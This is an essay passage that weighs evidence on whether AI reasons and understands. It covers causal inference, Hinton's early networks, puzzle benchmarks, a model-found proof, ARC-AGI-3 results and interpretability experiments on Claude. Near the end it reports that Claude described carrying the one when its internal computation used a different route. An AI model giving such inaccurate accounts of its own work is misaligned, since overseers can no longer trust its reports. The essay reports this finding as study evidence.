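Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for 2011, thinks intelligence requires a model of cause and effect. Suppose the needle of a barometer usually drops before a storm. A program that has seen enough weather records can learn that the probability of a storm is high when the needle is low. But if you push the needle down with your finger, no storm follows. Pearl writes these as two different quantities:

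P(storm | needle low) and P(storm | do(needle low))

The first comes from watching and the second from intervening, and you generally cannot calculate the second from observations without assumptions about what causes what. A third kind of question is about what would have happened if things had been different. In 2018 Pearl told *Quanta Magazine* that the achievements of deep learning amounted to "just curve fitting", which belongs to the first kind.

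This complaint is more precise than Hopcroft's. It partly overlaps with the bicycle example, since someone who knows what a seat is for can predict what happens if you remove it, but Hopcroft hasn't used Pearl's argument. Pearl has softened his position for language models. In 2023 he told *Amstat News*, the magazine of the American Statistical Association, that they can get around the limit because people who already had causal models wrote the text they train on.

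Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, told *IEEE Spectrum* in 2021 that AI matched people at low-level pattern recognition but only imitated them at the level of cognition. He said this before ChatGPT, so it reflects expert opinion at the time and doesn't assess today's models. Jordan was also less interested than Hopcroft in the word "intelligence". In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he says the goal is to make intelligence work in the real world, not to define it. His interviewer, Stephen Hanson, suggested "mapping" as a broader term than pattern recognition for what deep learning does.

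Peter Denning, another veteran computer scientist, goes further than any of them. In his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*, he argues that AI research has long depended on a mistaken assumption that Alan Turing made in 1950. According to TechNews, a Taiwanese technology site, he concludes that AI can never master tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright.

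Tacit knowledge is a serious problem for symbolic AI, but less clearly for deep learning, which does not need anyone to write the rules down. Denning's "never" can therefore be right only if some tacit knowledge leaves no usable trace in text, video or a robot's own practice. Hopcroft does not share Denning's conclusion and expected a solution within 40 years.

### Hinton's case that language models understand

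Geoffrey Hinton said almost the opposite at WAIC in July 2025. He argued that large language models understand language much as people do, and that people may themselves be something like large language models.

Hinton's argument starts from two old theories of word meaning. In one, a word's meaning is a set of features, so "cat" and "dog" are similar because both are animals, pets and so on. In the other, its meaning comes from its relations to other words. Hinton said a tiny language model he built in 1985 showed that the two theories fit together. The network learned features for each word and how the features of earlier words predict the next word, without storing any sentences.

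In the version of this work published in 1986, Hinton used two invented family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each and the same structure. Together they contained 104 facts of the form "Colin's father is James". He trained a network on 100 of them to supply the last name, and it could then answer most or all of the other four. The units that represented people had come to encode their nationality, generation and branch of the family. The network learned these concepts without being given them, because they were useful for prediction.

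Hinton considers today's models descendants of that network, with far more words, more layers and more complicated interactions. At WAIC he compared words to Lego blocks with perhaps thousands of dimensions. Unlike real Lego, each block can change shape to suit its neighbours, so "bank" takes one shape next to "river" and another next to "loan". Understanding a sentence means finding shapes for all the words that fit together. He thinks people understand sentences this way too, and that linguists who deny it have no working model of their own.

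The family-tree network is good evidence for the first half of the argument. It shows that a program trained only to predict can learn a concept that never appears in its data, which is close to what Hopcroft says pattern recognition does not do. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton build this into their account of the field, writing that their tradition sees "learning representations from data" as the essence of intelligence.

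The second half, that people work in the same way, is much less certain. A machine and a brain might both represent meaning with features but differ in which features they have and how they use them. For example, most people learn what "seat" means partly by sitting down, which a model trained only on text can't do. Hinton's Lego comparison explains how a network could understand a sentence, but it doesn't show that a particular model has the right features for a bicycle.

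He did point out one large advantage that machines have in the same speech. A person explaining something passes on perhaps 100 bits of information in a sentence. Identical copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then average their weights, which shares billions or trillions of numbers at once. If the ability to pass on knowledge sets humans apart, as Hopcroft says, then AI may be better than we are at part of it. Hopcroft does not seem to have responded to this.

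### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Some of this dispute is only about the word "intelligence". Hopcroft and Hinton agree that deep networks learn patterns from data, and that this has worked better than the logical approach. A network that learns good representations is intelligent to some degree if learning them is the essence of intelligence, but it may not be if intelligence also requires goals, as Sutton thinks. We can't choose between these definitions by experiment, although one may be more useful for a particular purpose.

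Hopcroft and Hinton do disagree about a fact, however. Hopcroft says that programs do not grasp the function or content of things, and Hinton says that language models grasp what sentences mean. There is evidence for Hinton's view if a model can answer new questions about an unfamiliar object, including what would happen if someone changed one of its parts, and researchers can find the concepts it uses to do so. This is true whatever anyone calls the ability. Pearl's distinction helps here because it separates questions that need a model of causes from those that a program could answer using associations in its data.

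How many examples a learner needs is also a factual question, if both sides count the learner's earlier experience. Denning's "never" is a prediction that present failures can't prove, though a machine could disprove it by mastering the skills he has in mind.

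## Does the evidence show that AI reasons and understands?

Hopcroft's claim assumes that current AI works by pattern recognition and that nothing that works this way reasons or understands. He has never set out these premises this way, but he needs both to conclude that AI lacks true intelligence.

The way engineers train networks supports the premise that AI works by recognizing patterns, but the premise that pattern recognition rules out reasoning needs separate support. Whether that second premise is true depends on what "pattern recognition" means. If it means finding the most similar stored example and copying its answer, it probably does rule out reasoning, but it's doubtful that today's models work like that. If it means anything a network learns from examples, today's models certainly do it, but we can't tell from that whether they can reason. The argument fails if it uses the broad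 meaning in one premise and the narrow meaning in the other.

One clear case of reasoning by a current system would show that current AI can reason, whereas failures can't prove that pattern recognition always falls short, because a better system might succeed. A defender of the claim could reply that such a system must be doing more than recognising patterns, but would then have to give up the premise that current AI only recognises patterns.

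People who call AI mere pattern recognition may be talking about its mechanism (it matches new inputs to old examples), its abilities (it can't reason its way to anything new or cope with the unfamiliar) or its concepts (it has no internal idea of what things are or what they are for). Hopcroft's bicycle example is about concepts. One of these criticisms might apply to a program when another doesn't. For example, a program might solve hard problems with a method nothing like human thought.

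### The failures of Hopcroft's early lectures

The science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop opened a 2019 *PNAS* article on the limits of deep learning with the example of a banana that a network labelled a toaster. Google researchers had placed a small sticker beside the banana, printed with a pattern they had computed to push the network towards that answer. Hopcroft's slides from the same year included a cat that a network labelled a tree or a horse.

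A person would see a banana with an odd sticker beside it. The network evidently relied on visual features that people ignore, so the example is good evidence about how it works. It also suggests that the network had not learned what a toaster is for, but it can't establish what a system with very different training has learned.

### Puzzles with too many steps

One of the best-known tests of whether language models reason is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by the Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025). They gave puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They used puzzles because a model may have seen the answers to a published mathematics test during training, and because they could raise the difficulty of a puzzle one step at a time.

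In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ - 1 moves, so five discs need 31 and eight need 255. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with another actor's agent unless the first actor's own agent is there too.

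On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did about as well as the reasoning models, or better. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds solved almost none of the hardest ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Near that point they also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Putting the full solution procedure in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, didn't help.

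Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed a river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. This is especially hard to reconcile with the view that such models had learned to plan. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few larger river crossings because they are rare on the web. If so, its success depended partly on how familiar the puzzle was, which supports Hopcroft's view that current AI works by recognizing patterns.

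Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote, that some of the failures came from the test itself. River crossings with six or more pairs have no solution if the boat holds three people, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. Long Tower of Hanoi answers also run into output limits. At about 10 tokens a move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can write out the solution for 12 discs but not for 13. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves 15 discs, they nearly always got it right.

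The revised version of the Apple paper drops the impossible crossings and all towers of more than 12 discs. The collapse remains, because it starts well below those sizes. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models cut their answers short. That may explain incomplete answers, but it doesn't explain wrong moves. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves required. The short program is weak evidence too, since it is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised, and Lawsen ran only a few trials.

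Claude's moves became less reliable as the puzzle grew, perhaps because there were more discs to keep track of. Occasional slips adding up over a longer answer would not explain so large a drop in accuracy. If Claude solved five discs 95% of the time and was equally likely to slip on every move, it would get through all 255 moves of the eight-disc puzzle about 66% of the time, but its actual accuracy was close to zero.

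The study therefore found a real limit on what the models of early 2025 could do reliably, but it is much weaker evidence that they couldn't reason at all. People also lose their place in long puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on the same ones.

### A new proof

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a proof that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. An internal Claude model found the proof. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026).

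When a globe turns, its axis stays where it is and the plane through its equator turns within itself. The axis and the plane are invariant subspaces, meaning that the rotation never carries a point out of them. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions has a similar invariant subspace. A point in such a space is an endless list of complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. An operator is a rule that turns each list into another while respecting addition and scaling, and it is bounded if it never stretches a list by more than some fixed factor.

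For example, one operator moves every number one place to the right and puts a zero in front:

(a, b, c, ...) → (0, a, b, ...)

Unlike the globe's rotation, which keeps its axis fixed, this rule keeps no single direction fixed. But if a list starts with zero, so does the result, so the lists that start with zero form an invariant subspace. The question is whether every bounded operator has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero, which always qualify. (The subspace must also be closed, meaning that it contains its limit points.) Claude's paper constructs an operator that has none, so the answer is no.

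The release includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier steps or from accepted axioms. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild, which passed three proof checkers. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces rather than Banach spaces in general, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

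If reasoning means reaching a conclusion through steps that depend on earlier ones, a proof is one of the clearest examples. The model can't have copied the proof, because nobody had settled the question. Per Enflo, who found the first counterexample for Banach spaces, had even posted a paper in 2023 arguing that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes. The model may have combined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too. A program could not have found the proof by generating random text until a checker accepted some of it, because almost no random text is a valid proof.

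This is strong evidence against the claim about abilities, at least if the claim means that current AI can't reason at all. It also contradicts Richard Sutton's statement at WAIC 2026 that current models cannot discover knowledge for themselves. Anthropic's researchers did read and confirm the argument and improve its presentation, and a mathematician worked with Claude on a proof that the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). But much of human mathematics also involved help from colleagues, and it still counts as reasoning.

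The proof is less informative about how the AI produced it. In August, Anthropic released detailed transcripts of Claude's work on an earlier result about the Riemann zeta function. Claude at first wrote sceptically about its own finding, and reached the result after "some encouraging prompts". Such transcripts record what a model wrote, which may differ from how it computed the answer.

Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable subject for AI, because it offers plenty of background knowledge and exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, argues that reasoning models do best under these two conditions.

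### Games without instructions

The foundation's own test, ARC-AGI-3, removes much of that help. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions or stated goal (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys. The player has to experiment to learn what each thing on the screen does and how to win, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

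ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a program can discover the function of objects it has never seen, although the objects are shapes in a simple game, not physical things. This is close to what Hopcroft asks for with his bicycle seat example, and to dealing with the unknown, which he thinks AI cannot do.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time:

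level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A model that takes 20 actions where a good human player takes 10 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing, a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the human player, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that finished only the first, as efficiently as a good human player, would score about 7%. The best model's score of 0.5% in March 2026 therefore means that the models were making almost no progress in the games.

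Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the foundation's November figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | none reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
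| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted one, the model keeps its earlier reasoning between moves and condenses that reasoning when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same change for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem, but had scored poorly on these games, so skill in one area doesn't guarantee skill in the other.

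The adapted setup keeps the model's own reasoning, which adds no knowledge of the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking. This differs from a strategy that researchers built by hand, which the foundation found in the spring had raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. In that case, most of the intelligence came from the researchers. The 70.3% is the safer figure for comparing companies, but the 100% is a fair measure of what this model can do with a working memory.

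The memory matters more than the amount of thinking. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, so long written reasoning before each move wasn't the main source of that score.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand. In one game, it recorded which way a hub was facing, how long various mechanisms were and what each control did. It then used these notes to plan. An internal record of what things do, which works on new levels, would be a large part of understanding an object's function.

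Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, was impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomed the symbolic models but said nobody knew how robust the ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. Mowshowitz describes one such problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted. This is an informal judgement from users' experience, but recognising what a request is for is surely part of understanding it.

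A high score may also come from preparation. The foundation suspects that models had learned from many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour codes without being given them. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps most of the games private and makes them unlike the public ones, which reduces this risk but can't remove it. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition with a system that runs offline and scored 72.56%. Entrants could design their systems for these games, so a score that high doesn't necessarily show general intelligence.

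The "100%" figure is also a limited comparison with people. The foundation accepted a game if at least two of ten people finished it, so an average person would not finish all of them. But the score counts only actions, not the cost of the thinking between them. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while people finish most of the games in a few minutes.

Even with these reservations, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't handle anything unfamiliar. That claim fairly described the models of March 2026, but it was out of date by September.

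### Looking for concepts inside a model

All these tests measure only a model's outputs. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to see what happens inside a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin".

The model might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. To find out, the researchers trained a simpler network to imitate the model's inner layers using features. These are patterns of activity that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers found a group of features that responded to Texas and lay between those for Dallas and those for Austin.

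Finding such features shows only a correlation, so the researchers intervened. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on the ones the model used for California, without changing the sentence. The model then answered "Sacramento". Judea Pearl draws the same distinction between observing and intervening when he contrasts watching a barometer with pushing its needle. Because changing the Texas features changed the answer, the model must have been using them.

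The experiment bears on both mechanism and concepts. To answer this question, the model combined two facts through an intermediate idea, which is a small piece of reasoning. The idea was also general enough that when the researchers swapped in another state, the model gave that state's capital.

But they also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a memorised association alongside the two-step route. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The simpler network is an imperfect copy of the model, and "Texas" is the researchers' own name for a group of features. A concept that links cities to capitals is also limited, and this example doesn't test whether the model has any idea what a state government does.

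Another of their examples shows that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one route to approximate the answer and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. A transcript is therefore weak evidence of how a model works, whether the model is proving a theorem or failing at the Tower of Hanoi.
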